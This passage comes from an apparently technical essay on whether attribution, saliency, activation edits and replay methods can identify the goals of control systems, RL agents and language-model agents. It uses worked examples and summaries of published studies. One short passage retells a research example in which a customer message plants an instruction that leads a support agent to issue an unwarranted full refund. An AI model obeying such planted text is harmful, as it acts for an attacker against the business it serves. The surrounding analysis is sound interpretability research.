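An agent's policy is the function that turns what it observes into an action. Suppose the policy is o = −30i. Its gradient, the rate at which the output changes with the input, is −30, which is the true system function. Calculating the gradient takes one pass through the network and doesn't involve the environment, so F has no effect on it. The gradient also doesn't depend on how much the data vary, so it is correct even when good control keeps the input almost constant. A line fitted to noisy recordings of the same loop could have a very different slope.

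The analyst can also recover the reference value from the same pass. If o = G(r − i), then r = i + o/G. In the earlier example, a disturbance of 10 left the input at 0.32 and the output at −9.68, so r is 0.32 − 9.68/30, or about 0. If the policy is nonlinear, the gradient describes it only near the present input, but the analyst can still find the reference value by trying other inputs until the policy makes no correction.

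The signs of the gradients are also useful. Suppose a policy for the video game Pong moves the paddle at a speed of 30 times the gap between ball and paddle. Its gradient is +30 for the ball's height and −30 for the paddle's. Equal and opposite gradients suggest that the policy responds to the gap, which is therefore a candidate for the controlled variable even though both objects move. Many methods lose this information because they report only the size of each gradient.

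So the illusion doesn't arise for a policy without memory, as long as the analyst asks only about the network's inputs. It can arise if the analyst asks about objects in the world, if the policy has a memory, or if the goal never changes.

### When a disturbance gets the credit

Suppose the language model that manages servers now receives traffic reports as well as the response time. It corrects the gap between response time and target with a gain of 30, and also uses the reports to directly cancel half the effect of any rise in traffic. Its policy is o = 30(r − i) − 0.5d. If F = 1 and the traffic would raise the response time by 10 without the model's action, the output settles at −9.84 and the response time at 0.16 above its average.

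The table compares two ways of explaining this action. The last column multiplies each gradient by how far that quantity is from its average. For a linear policy, SHAP, a popular attribution method, gives the same values if it treats the inputs as independent.

| What the policy receives | Gradient of the action | Contribution to this action, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | −30 | −4.84 |
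| Traffic report | −0.5 | −5.00 |
| Target response time, which never changes | +30 | 0 |

The response time matters 60 times as much as the traffic report when measured by gradients, but the traffic report accounts for just over half of the action when measured by contributions. Both calculations are correct. The response time contributes little only because the model keeps it steady. Someone who took the largest contribution as a sign of the model's goal would pick traffic, which is the disturbance. Yet if the model had never received the traffic reports, its output would have settled at −9.68, less than 2 percent smaller.

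Real attributions can also list a controlled variable and a disturbance together. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) to train a policy to run the compressors in factory compressed-air systems. The reward penalized energy use, frequent switching and pressure above a fixed reference. Gradients and SHAP both identified the system pressure and the forecast of demand as the main influences on the policy. The attributions don't show which is the controlled variable and which is the disturbance, but pressure is probably the controlled variable because the compressors can change the pressure in the tank but not the demand for air.

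The researchers had written that physics into their simulator, so they knew the answer. They also fed the policy hand-made situations, such as a range of pressures combined with rising forecasts. Such a sweep is a good way to look for a reference value because it can reveal the pressure at which the policy stops correcting.

The illusion returns in its original form when someone measures how the action depends on the traffic itself after letting the loop settle. For the simpler policy that sees only the response time, the result hardly depends on the gain. Differentiating through the environment would be just as uninformative, and this is now possible for some environments. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) presents a version of the Atari 2600 console rebuilt as a program that supports gradients. The program exactly matched the memory and screen of a reference version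 in all 64 games tested.

In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, but the straightforward gradient from the joystick to the screen was zero because the cannon's position passes through a whole-number index, which has no useful gradient. When Maier and colleagues replaced this step with a smooth approximation, the estimated effect on moving the cannon right was +35.7 for pushing right, −35.7 for pushing left and zero for pushing up or down.

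They did not study a trained player. If someone connected one, the zero gradient would make the loop look open, and the corrected gradient, followed around the whole loop, would mostly describe the game. It would be better to calculate G from the player's network and F from the console separately, then multiply them. Strong negative feedback around some quantity would be good evidence that the player controls it.

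### Policies with memory

At each step, Kennaway's simulated controller adds 0.1 times the gap between reference and input to its previous output. That gap is typically 0.043, so each step's input moves the output by about 0.004, while the output has a spread of about 1. An attribution method that treats the stored output and the new input as separate influences would give the stored output over 99 percent of the credit. The new input would look irrelevant, although the stored output is itself built up from earlier inputs.

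The gradient for the current input is also only −0.1, which makes the controller look weak. An analyst can correct this by following the gradient back through the memory to earlier inputs. Each earlier input also has a gradient of −0.1, and the gradients for a thousand inputs, covering one second, add up to the true gain of −100. This sum treats the inputs as fixed, as they are in a recording, but in the running loop a change to one input would alter the later ones.

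The compressor policy also had a recurrent memory, but Bezold and colleagues' gradient formula covers only the current observation. Any control the policy exercised by accumulating errors in its memory would therefore look weaker than it was.

Language models usually keep their memory in the text they reread at each step. Suppose a model has 18 servers running and decides, based on the response time, that it needs one more. If its action is "set the number of servers to 19", attribution traces most of the 19 to the line that reports 18 servers. If its action is "add one server", attribution traces it to the response time. The decision is the same in both cases, so attributing the change in output better shows what the model is responding to than attributing the total.

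### Goals that never change

The target response time in the table has a gradient of +30 and a contribution of zero. The zero follows from how Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, divide credit. They come from game theory, where they are used to share a payoff among players. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the version for an agent's behavior, which divides among the features the difference between the probability of an action when all features of the situation are known and its expected probability when none are. Each feature's share is the average difference that learning it makes to the expected probability, over the possible sets of features already known.

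If a feature has the same value throughout the data, learning that value never makes any difference. Its share of the attribution is then exactly zero, even if the policy depends on it completely. Correlations fail too, because a constant can't correlate with anything.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes explanations of an agent's behavior, the outcomes it achieves and its predictions. The distinction matters because, as *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) points out, applying Shapley values to a policy explains the agent's decisions but not its performance. But a constant goal gets a Shapley value of zero in all three kinds of explanation if the goal is treated as unknown by averaging over data in which it never varies.

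The analyst can fix this by comparing the action with what the agent would have done under a different goal, which requires knowing where the goal is. If the goal is in the prompt, the analyst can edit it. If training has built the goal into the weights, attribution to inputs cannot find it, because no input represents it. The analyst would then have to infer the reference value from the policy's responses, as in the simple case above.

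Control engineers have noticed part of this problem. Porcari, Materassi and Formentin (2025), in *eXplainable AI for data driven control*, object that standard explanation methods describe static relationships and overlook the feedback between a controller and the machine it runs. They record a controller's behavior and assume that it minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort. They calculate the weights that best reproduce the recordings and test the method on simulated controllers whose true weights they know.

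An engineer can learn from the weights how much error the controller tolerates to save effort, which is closer to a goal than a list of influential inputs. But the engineer has to assume that the controller steers toward zero, so the method doesn't identify the reference value. Such weights also exist for a wide range of linear controllers that keep a system stable, so finding them isn't evidence that the controller represents a goal internally.

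Another proposal, *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (2026), fits a simple stand-in for the controller near the situation of interest. The stand-in has to match the controller's outputs and, optionally, its closed-loop responses. The second requirement is a weak test when control is good, because a stand-in with twice the controller's gain would respond to slow disturbances almost identically. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from matching the outputs.

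### Saliency maps of game-playing agents

Before they applied attribution to language-model agents, researchers tried to explain game-playing agents with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that relied on such maps. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

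Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations by changing the state of the game instead of blurring or masking pixels. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Saliency maps often highlight a gap in the wall, called a tunnel, and people had concluded that the agent aims at tunnels. When they shifted or mirrored the bricks, the highlighting did not move with the tunnel, although that explanation predicts it would. It depended heavily on where the tunnel was on the screen.

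In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by varying amounts, but the score's salience followed almost the same course. The correlation between the changes in reward and in salience was between 0.04 and 0.27. The saliency maps showed an input that affected the agent's reward, but not how the agent used it.

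The third test concerned the idea that enemies become more salient as they come closer because the agent has learned to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first looked for a correlation between distance and salience in ordinary play, reasoning that causation almost always produces statistical dependence. This is the faithfulness assumption, and a closed loop can violate it. If an agent kept enemies at a steady distance, distance would vary little, so it might not correlate with salience even if it had an effect. Their conclusion that distance has little effect on salience holds because they also moved the enemies closer and farther away, and salience barely changed. But their advice that a lack of dependence alone can be strong evidence against causation is unsafe when the agent controls one of the variables.

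They studied only agents without recurrent memory, and warned that repeated interventions would work poorly on agents that have it.

Later research has combined saliency with tests of behavior. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added up the saliency of all the pixels in each object and tracked the totals during training. In Breakout, agents trained with two of four learning algorithms ended up with about 60 percent of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20 percent for the other two. Changing the color of the bricks made the first group fail almost completely during parts of training but hardly affected the second. Changing the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on either group.

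In a version of Pong with two balls, agents usually went for the ball that had received more attention. Agents that earned no reward for hitting the second ball still gave it some attention and sometimes hit it. Beylier and colleagues also trained simulated arms to press buttons, and arms trained with moving buttons gave them more attention than arms trained with fixed buttons did. These tests show that saliency can identify the inputs an agent relies on, much as covering a cursor with cardboard did for Powers's subjects.

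The saliency totals don't provide a candidate for the controlled variable. In Pong, they give one number for the ball and another for the paddle, but a good player may be keeping the gap between them steady. To test this, the researchers could push the paddle away from the ball and see whether the agent restores the gap.

### One action of a language-model agent

For a language-model agent, the equivalent of a saliency map is a score for each earlier part of the text. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) reveal the agent's history to the model one component at a time and record the probability the model assigns to the action the agent took. A component's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability when the component is added. Within the highest-scoring components, they rank sentences by how much the probability falls without each one and how well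 each one alone supports the action.

One of the eight test cases involves an agent that chooses where to leave a package. The user reports a heavy rainstorm, and the agent moves the delivery from the front door to the garage. The top-ranked entries are those in the agent's memory that record heavy rain and a high risk level.

This correctly identifies what changed the decision. But the rain is a disturbance, and the agent may be controlling the risk to the package. If the front door had a roof over it, the same storm might require no action. The agent's instructions included rules for changing the location, so it may instead have been following a rule about weather. Telling the agent about a storm when the front door is sheltered would help distinguish these explanations.

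Revealing text in order of arrival can favor disturbances, because an agent usually receives its goal first. Suppose the probability of moving the package is 1 percent with neither the instructions nor the storm report, 5 percent with only the instructions, 2 percent with only the report and 90 percent with both. The credit, in natural logarithms, depends on the method:

| Method | Credit to the instructions | Credit to the storm report |
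|---|---|---|
| Reveal in order of arrival | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Remove one and keep the other | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Average over both orders (Shapley values) | 2.7 | 1.8 |

Only the first method ranks the storm report higher. Qian and colleagues also define the score only from the second component on, because the first has no earlier text to compare with. If the first component is the system prompt, where developers usually put an agent's standing instructions, those instructions get no score.

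To check the sentence rankings, five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to each action, and a sentence counted as correct only if all five had marked it. The top-ranked sentence was correct 94 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for two existing methods. Those figures match 15 and 13 correct out of 16, so the difference is probably only two cases. The annotators' judgments also don't establish which sentences influenced the model. People who watched the rubber-band video were poor at recognizing a purpose from its visible effects, and annotators who read an agent's transcript may have the same difficulty.

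Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, tested the arrival-order method on a much larger scale. Their benchmark has 1,351 records of agents at work, each with one component labeled as the root cause of the final behavior. The method ranked that component first in 37 percent of cases overall:

| Final behavior | Labeled cause ranked first |
|---|---|
| Carrying out the user's task | 62% |
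| Unsafe action | 34% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 15% |

The method did best on ordinary tasks, so a component doesn't always lose credit by arriving early. A request that spells out an action makes that action likely as soon as the request appears.

The refusals reveal more about the labels. In one example, an agent refuses to run a skill, a packaged set of instructions, after discovering it is harmful, and the skill's malicious description is labeled as the root cause. The description triggered the refusal, but a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes largely from its training and is the same in every conversation, so no component of the record contains it. The labeled cause is the disturbance, and a method that found the agent's standing goal would get no credit for it.

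*Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) specifies the question that each attribution should answer. When an agent cancels a flight, one auditor may want to know which company rule allowed it and another where the reservation number came from, and the answers differ. The benchmark contains 1,396 such questions about agents in simulated environments. The correct answer to each is the step where the relevant information or rule first took effect. Human reviewers checked these labels, which the researchers define as describing the visible history, not the causes inside the acting model.

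The method compares the agent's action with an alternative that leaves out the part being explained. For a question about a reservation number, the alternative is to proceed without committing to that number. Small open models then calculate which parts of the history most affect the choice between the two. A combination of three models, with a fourth to settle disagreements, found the correct source for 64.5 percent of the test questions. The best large model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so for 60.4 percent when the researchers asked it directly.

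The results differ widely by type of question. For questions about which rule governed an action, the method was right 86 percent of the time and Sonnet 54 percent. Here the answer is part of the agent's standing instructions, so a well-chosen alternative action can help identify text that an average over the data would score at zero. But these clauses are mostly rules for acting, such as getting the customer's confirmation before changing a record, and don't necessarily show what the agent would work to keep steady.

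For questions about where a value came from, the method found the source 37 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for Sonnet. In 73 percent of the method's errors, it chose a later mention of the value. In one case, it chose a step where the agent reused a ZIP code instead of the earlier step that had retrieved it from the customer's order history. This resembles the memory problem, in which a stored copy is credited instead of the observations that produced it.

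Liu and colleagues designed the method for agents whose weights are secret, so its gradients come from the small models, not the agent. The defense that the gradient measures the true system function doesn't apply, because that defense requires the agent's own weights. Some small models that agreed less often with the agent's actions were better at finding the sources. Two agents with very different gains would get exactly the same attribution if they produced the same transcript.

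## Interventions on the activations of acting agents

Researchers can overwrite some of a network's activations, let the agent keep acting, and see where it ends up. Ending up somewhere new doesn't show that they have found and changed the agent's goal, because an edit to what it perceives can have the same result.

### A maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, edited a network that had been rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes toward the corner. The researchers could predict its choice 82 percent of the time from three distances, such as the distance from the cheese to the square where the two routes split. Always guessing the cheese would have been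 right 71 percent of the time.

The activations of a layer about halfway through the network form 128 grids whose positions correspond to positions in the maze. In 11 of these grids, the researchers saw high values wherever the cheese was. Every time the network chose a move, they set just one of the layer's 32,768 values, in a single grid, to +5.5. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

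To measure the effect, they calculated how likely the agent was to walk straight to the chosen square and converted this into an average probability per step. In mazes 13 squares wide, editing one grid gave 0.65 and editing all 11 gave 0.70. Moving real cheese to the square worked better than either edit. At 0.65 per step, the agent has only about a 1 percent chance of walking straight to a square ten steps away, although it may still get there after pauses and detours.

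Mini and colleagues' results fit better with edits to what the network perceives than with edits to its goals, although they called the 11 grids goal representations and described their edits as using the network's "internal motivational API". When they replaced the 11 grids with activations from a maze with the cheese in another place, the agent behaved as if the cheese were there. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely move at the fork in 40 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent when the cheese in the other maze was in the same place. Subtracting the difference that the presence of cheese makes to the activations often had the same effect as preventing the network from perceiving the cheese. Adding that difference had no effect on how often the agent went for the cheese, which would be odd if the difference represented a desire for cheese, but less odd if it represented seeing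 cheese that was already in view.

An agent that heads for wherever it perceives cheese has the same goal before and after such an edit.

### Perception errors and reference shifts

In a loop with G = 30, F = 1, a reference value of 0 and no disturbance, the input i equals the output. If an edit makes the system perceive its input as 1 higher than it is, the output becomes −30(i + 1), and solving i = −30(i + 1) gives i = −30/31, or about −0.97. If the edit instead lowers the reference value from 0 to −1, the output becomes 30(−1 − i), which is the same expression, so the input again settles at about −0.97.

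Raising the perceived input has the same effect on the output as lowering the reference by the same amount, at every gain and under every disturbance, because the output depends only on the gap between the reference and the perceived input. A researcher who records only the input, output and disturbance therefore can't tell the two edits apart, however long the experiment runs.

In the language model that manages servers, one edit would make the response time seem 10 milliseconds longer than it is, and the other would lower the target by 10 milliseconds. Either edit would make the model run more servers, and the service would speed up by nearly 10 milliseconds. To tell which of these changes an edit made, the researcher has to look outside this loop, for example at other behavior that uses the same perception. If the model perceives the response time as too long, it should also give the wrong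 number when asked for it.

A third possibility is that the edit merely triggers a habit, such as adding a server. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes how psychologists separate habits from goals. A goal combines with new knowledge, so a rat with a goal needs little further training to stop going to the old place when experimenters move the water in a maze. The equivalent test for the server model would block its usual action and check whether it finds another way to speed up the service.

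| What the researcher does | If the edited feature is a perception | If it is a reference value | If it only triggers an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds the model a wide range of response times | The feature changes with them | The feature stays the same | The feature changes when the action does |
| Asks for the current response time while the edit is on | The answer is wrong | The answer is right | The answer is right |
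| Prevents the model from adding servers | The model looks for another way to speed up the service | The model looks for another way to speed up the service | The model doesn't look for another way |

The researcher has to feed in the response times by hand because, in ordinary recordings, a feature that represents a well-controlled response time looks almost as constant as the target. Asking for the response time can also mislead if the network holds several copies of a perception and the edit changes only one. The maze network probably holds several copies, since moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 grids.

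Reference values can also change with the world. When the soldier points at a helicopter, his pointing loop sets the reference value for his arm, so that value changes as the helicopter moves. A researcher could mistake such a reference value for a perception.

### Edited plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error and carried a memory from one move to the next. They trained probes on this memory to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible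 answer for each. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes, such as a path from a box to a target.

The researchers then made 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. At every move, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the agent's memory at the squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route, but only until the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

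| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The results for random vectors varied widely. For the agent's route, their standard deviation was above 30 percentage points in every layer, so some random vectors must have diverted the agent quite often. The probe vectors still worked far more reliably.

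The agent played each puzzle to the end in these experiments, so the environment responded fully. The results are strong evidence that the agent uses its plans to choose its moves. But every successful edit changed only how the agent got all four boxes onto their targets, which is the outcome it had learned to reach.

Bush and colleagues also edited plans in 200 puzzles that the agent always failed because it began by pushing a box into the entrance of a corridor it needed. It could solve most of them if they made it wait a few moves first, which gave it time to improve its plan. Adding the right plan vectors let it solve such puzzles without waiting, so the edit helped the agent reach a goal it already had.

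The plans resemble the reference value for the soldier's arm because another process sets them and changes them when the world changes. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route partway through a puzzle, the agent planned a way around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the agent changed its plan in some puzzles but not in others. A researcher who checked only whether the plans change with the world would therefore classify them as perceptions.

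An agent also responds to "never" on the short route much as it responds to a wall there. The success rates don't show whether the edited agent treats those squares as blocked or has planned not to use them. To find out, Bush and colleagues could check whether the edit also changes how the network represents walls.

### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate an agent's beliefs from its pursuit of a goal. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a grid as text and asked it to move to a goal square, one step at a time. A probe recovered the approximate positions of the agent and the goal from the model's activations, but was less reliable for walls.

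The researchers then judged each move against both the true grid and the grid they had decoded from the activations. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded one. They concluded that inaccurate maps, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial share of the agent's mistakes. This applies the distinction between a perception error and a different reference value to ordinary behavior, without an edit. But the 58 percent needs a baseline, because two of the four possible moves on an open grid usually bring the agent closer to the goal. A decoded map with the goal in the wrong place would therefore make many mistakes look right by chance.

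They also patched in activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was in a different position, using pairs of grids with no best move in common. Patching any one of three layers did not change the next move in any of 456 runs, while patching every layer at once always changed it. When the two grids had the same best move, patching did not change the move in any of 144 runs.

Patching every layer was almost certain to work, because doing so at the text that describes the grid is nearly the same as showing the model the other grid, and doing so just before the model writes its move copies the other run's answer. Neither result shows that the model has a goal or where it would store one.

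Arghal and colleagues learned more about what attracts the agent by putting a key in grids that had no door to open. The agent picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a key on it, the agent picked up the key 67 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games.

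The three studies differ in how much the environment could respond:

| Study | What the researchers changed | For how long | What they measured | Did the environment respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini and colleagues | Activations that follow the cheese | Every move | Probability of walking straight to a chosen square | Only through the agent's position |
| Bush and colleagues | Planned moves held in memory | Every move on the short route, and until the agent passed the start of the long route | Whether the agent solved the puzzle by the long route | Yes, until the puzzle ended |
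| Arghal and colleagues | Activations that carry the grid or the answer | One decision | The next move | No |

### Brief and lasting edits

How long an edit lasts matters because a control loop corrects the effects of its own earlier errors. Kennaway's simulated controller, for example, corrects a tenth of the perceived gap between its input and its reference value at each step. With a reference value of 0 and no disturbance, an edit could make the input seem 1 higher than it is, either for a single step or permanently.

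| Steps after the edit begins | Input, if the edit lasts one step | Input, if the edit lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 10 | −0.04 | −0.65 |
| 22 | −0.01 | −0.90 |
| 44 | −0.001 | −0.99 |

The two edits have the same effect after one step. Measuring only the next action, as Arghal and colleagues did, would not reveal that one effect later fades while the other grows almost tenfold.

A brief edit can have a permanent result if the agent can't undo what it did, such as pushing a box into a corner. When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" vectors and added only the brief direction vectors, they had less success, especially in changing the agent's own route. They suggest that the agent plans its own path differently from a box's path. A control loop could also produce this difference, because the agent can always walk back from a wrong turn but can't always push a box back.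 The researchers could test this by recording how often the agent turned around.

Language models can correct themselves by reading their own text. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday topics. As the models wrote, the researchers steered them by repeatedly adding a vector for an unrelated concept to their activations. They asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain probability while steering it toward body positions. It began writing about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. The model restarted like this in 7.4 percent of responses, and about half of the restarts improved the answer. Without steering, the researchers found no restarts in 7,892 responses.

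To find out what triggers a restart, the researchers gave the off-topic beginnings to the same model without steering. It restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent in the matching steered runs. About 95 percent of its restarts succeeded, compared with about 50 percent under steering. So the text alone can trigger a correction. This is a real closed loop, because the model's output becomes its input and the model can act to bring the output back to the question.

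Steering affects the model both when it reads and when it writes, which may be why the steered model restarts less often. A loop relies on its perception to correct errors in its output, so it cannot correct errors in the perception itself.

This loop is also weak. More than 92 percent of the steered responses contained no explicit restart, the only kind the researchers counted. Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track raised the share with restarts to 31.7 percent, but each restart was about as likely to succeed as before.

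Some of the recovery isn't control, because a language model that has just written about probability tends to stay on that subject. In a separate comparison, steered text scored 8.7 for relevance with no on-topic text before it, 30.4 after ordinary on-topic text, and 54.5 after a real correction. The on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement, and McKenzie and colleagues could not determine what explains the rest.

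### Compensation inside a single pass

A network can also seem to repair itself within a single pass, before the agent has acted. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer in a language model with that layer's output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer and made up for part of the loss.

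The researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is the layer's own contribution to the answer, with later layers frozen. The total effect also includes how later layers change when the researchers replace that layer. The researchers expected the total effect to be at least as large, since damage to one layer should spread to others, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

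Within a single pass, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so a later layer can't receive the final answer or affect the layer that the researchers replaced. The effect therefore isn't feedback within that pass, although it looks like feedback because a disturbance to the answer seems to produce an opposing response.

Compensation may not require any part of the network to react. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the effect on the answer. The researchers gradually varied the signal from these neurons between its normal value and its value for the opposite answer, and measured the contribution of 81 later components. For 68 of them, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the signal, and in 52 of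 those 68 it moved in the opposite direction.

Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 components counterweights. One of them, in the Gemma model, initially reduced the lead of the right answer by 2.1 units, but increased it by 3.9 once the researchers had pushed the signal far enough the other way. A counterweight opposes the signal even in the intact model, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. The researchers describe the apparent repair as the "passive release of a pre-existing coupling". They could partly predict the strength of each coupling from the network's weights alone.

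The evidence for this explanation comes mainly from one kind of question. The researchers also tested it on a well-studied group of attention heads in the small model GPT-2, where seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the same rule. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) had found that compensation is noisy and comes partly from normalization, which rescales the activations to a standard size, so removing one component can make all the others larger. In the true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues attributed at most 4.5 percent of the compensation to this rescaling.

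A fixed counterweight can suppress a change as well as a feedback loop does, but it is much more sensitive to changes in its own strength. If a later component always adds −0.97 times an earlier signal, only 0.03 of any change in that signal reaches the output, about the same share as in a loop with a gain of 30. Weakening the component by 10 percent raises the share to 0.13, while reducing the loop's gain by 10 percent raises its share only from 0.032 to 0.036.

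Researchers can also tell a fixed counterweight from a feedback loop by adding a disturbance after the compensating component, because only the loop would correct it.

When researchers look for goals by removing parts of a network, counterweights create the same problem as in Weinberger's example of exercise and eating. A small total effect doesn't show that the removed part was unimportant.

### Regulation without a separate reference value

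Searching for a network's reference value assumes that the network has one as a separate part. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, objects to the same assumption in psychology. He was responding to essays that explained the brain as a collection of thermostat-like loops, each with a set point (a reference value) and a component that compares it with the input.

Byrnes's counterexample is a group of hunger neurons in the hypothalamus. A hormone from the empty stomach excites them, while hormones from the full gut and from fat cells inhibit them. The neurons affect hunger, pain tolerance and how much energy the body spends on keeping warm. Byrnes agrees that this is feedback control, but he can't find a clear set point, comparator or error signal in it. In a note he added in July 2026, he points to research on "settling points" as an alternative to set points.

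A system can act as if it had a reference value without storing one. Suppose its output is o = 300 − 30i, which equals 30(10 − i). The system then behaves as though its reference were 10. Powers's definition of the reference level also gives 10, because the output is zero when i = 10.

But the researcher has no separate reference to edit. Changing the 300 to 330 moves the reference to 11 and doesn't change the gain. Changing the 30 to 60 doubles the gain but also moves the reference to 5, so an edit meant to change how strongly the system responds would also change its apparent goal. A trained network could spread such constants across many weights, and a search of its activations for a feature with the value 10 would find nothing.

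When the gain is low, the settled value is also a poor guide to the reference. A system with the output o = 10 − i has a reference of 10 too, but its gain is only 1. With F = 1, its input settles at 5 without a disturbance and at 10 with a disturbance of 10. A researcher who took the settled value as this system's goal would be mistaken, because that value depends as much on the disturbance as on the reference.

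The maze network's attraction to the top right corner may not come from a separate reference value either. Mini and colleagues found a vector that drew the agent further into the corner when they added it, but subtracting it did not weaken the attraction. If the vector represented a value that they could raise or lower, they might have expected subtraction to weaken it. The network may head for the corner simply because training left it with weights that favor moving up and right.

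Powers's test for the controlled variable still works on systems like these, because it doesn't require any part of the system to store a reference value.

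## Replaying the recorded runs of language-model agents

Powers's test needs a disturbance and a system that is free to respond to it. Researchers can supply both by replaying a recorded run of an agent. They restart the agent from one step, change something there, and see how the run ends. So far they have mostly used replay to find which step caused a failure, and the answer depends on how they let the agent respond in the later steps.

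Suppose a language-model agent is furnishing an office through a series of orders, with instructions to spend exactly its budget, and an early order costs $10 too much. If a researcher replays the later orders unchanged, the run ends $10 over budget, which is the direct effect of the overspending. If the agent can instead decide again at every later step, it may switch to cheaper chairs. With a loop gain of 30 over the rest of the run, it ends 10/31 of a dollar, or 32 cents, over budget, which is the total effect.

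The open-loop answer is 10 dollars, which follows from the prices and would be the same for an agent that ignored its budget. The closed-loop answer is 32 cents, and the gap between the two shows that the agent is controlling its spending. Their ratio is about 31, one more than the loop gain. Someone who looked only at the total effect would conclude that the overspending hardly mattered, and would miss that the agent saved 9.68 dollars elsewhere to make up for it.

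McGrath and colleagues compared the same two effects within a single pass of a network, where feedback can't cause a gap between them. Feedback can cause a gap across the steps of a run, because the agent sees what its earlier orders cost.

### Drawing one step again

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool that intervenes on one step of a run and then lets the agent generate every later step anew. The researcher can resample the agent's action from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or swap in another model from that step onward. Because a language model's choices are partly random, the tool repeats each replay many times and reports how often the run ends badly.

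In Shah's example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The call that issued the refund only carried out a decision from one step earlier, so a developer who changed that call would be fixing the wrong step.

Shah bases attribution on resampling an action from the unchanged model, which changes only the random draw at that step. But the agent then also redoes every later step. Suppose a run has three steps and fails only if the agent makes a mistake at step 2, which it does 30 percent of the time. In a failed run, resampling step 2 cuts the failure rate from 100 to 30 percent. Resampling step 1 has the same effect, even if step 1 is irrelevant, because the agent then redoes step 2 as well.

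Shah's solution, the point-of-commitment rule, places the cause at the latest step where drawing again still makes a detectable difference. In the three-step run, that is step 2.

With an agent that usually corrects itself, the rule can select a later step than the original mistake. Suppose the office agent usually reviews its spending before the last order and returns something if it is over budget, but in one run it skips the review. Repeating that step would usually make the run succeed, and repeating any later step would not, so the rule would select the skipped review rather than the overspending. This is useful to a developer because it shows where correction failed, but it doesn't show where the disturbance came from.

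A single-step method also can't divide the blame when a run fails only if two steps both go wrong. Shah handles this case with Shapley values, using steps in place of input features. In an artificial example, the two steps received 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant third step received almost nothing. These figures are consistent with each of the two steps going wrong 30 percent of the time. Repeating both then leaves a 9 percent chance of failure, so the blame to be divided totals 0.91. Repeating one step at a time would give 0.91 to the earlier step and 0.70 to the later one, counting much of the blame twice.

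Shah tested the method on this model and on a three-step model with a decisive middle step, and it recovered the right answer in both. Neither test used a real language model. *CausalFlow* (2026) also replaces a step and reruns the later ones, but it does so to find repairs that turn a failure into a success.

### Reusing the same random draws

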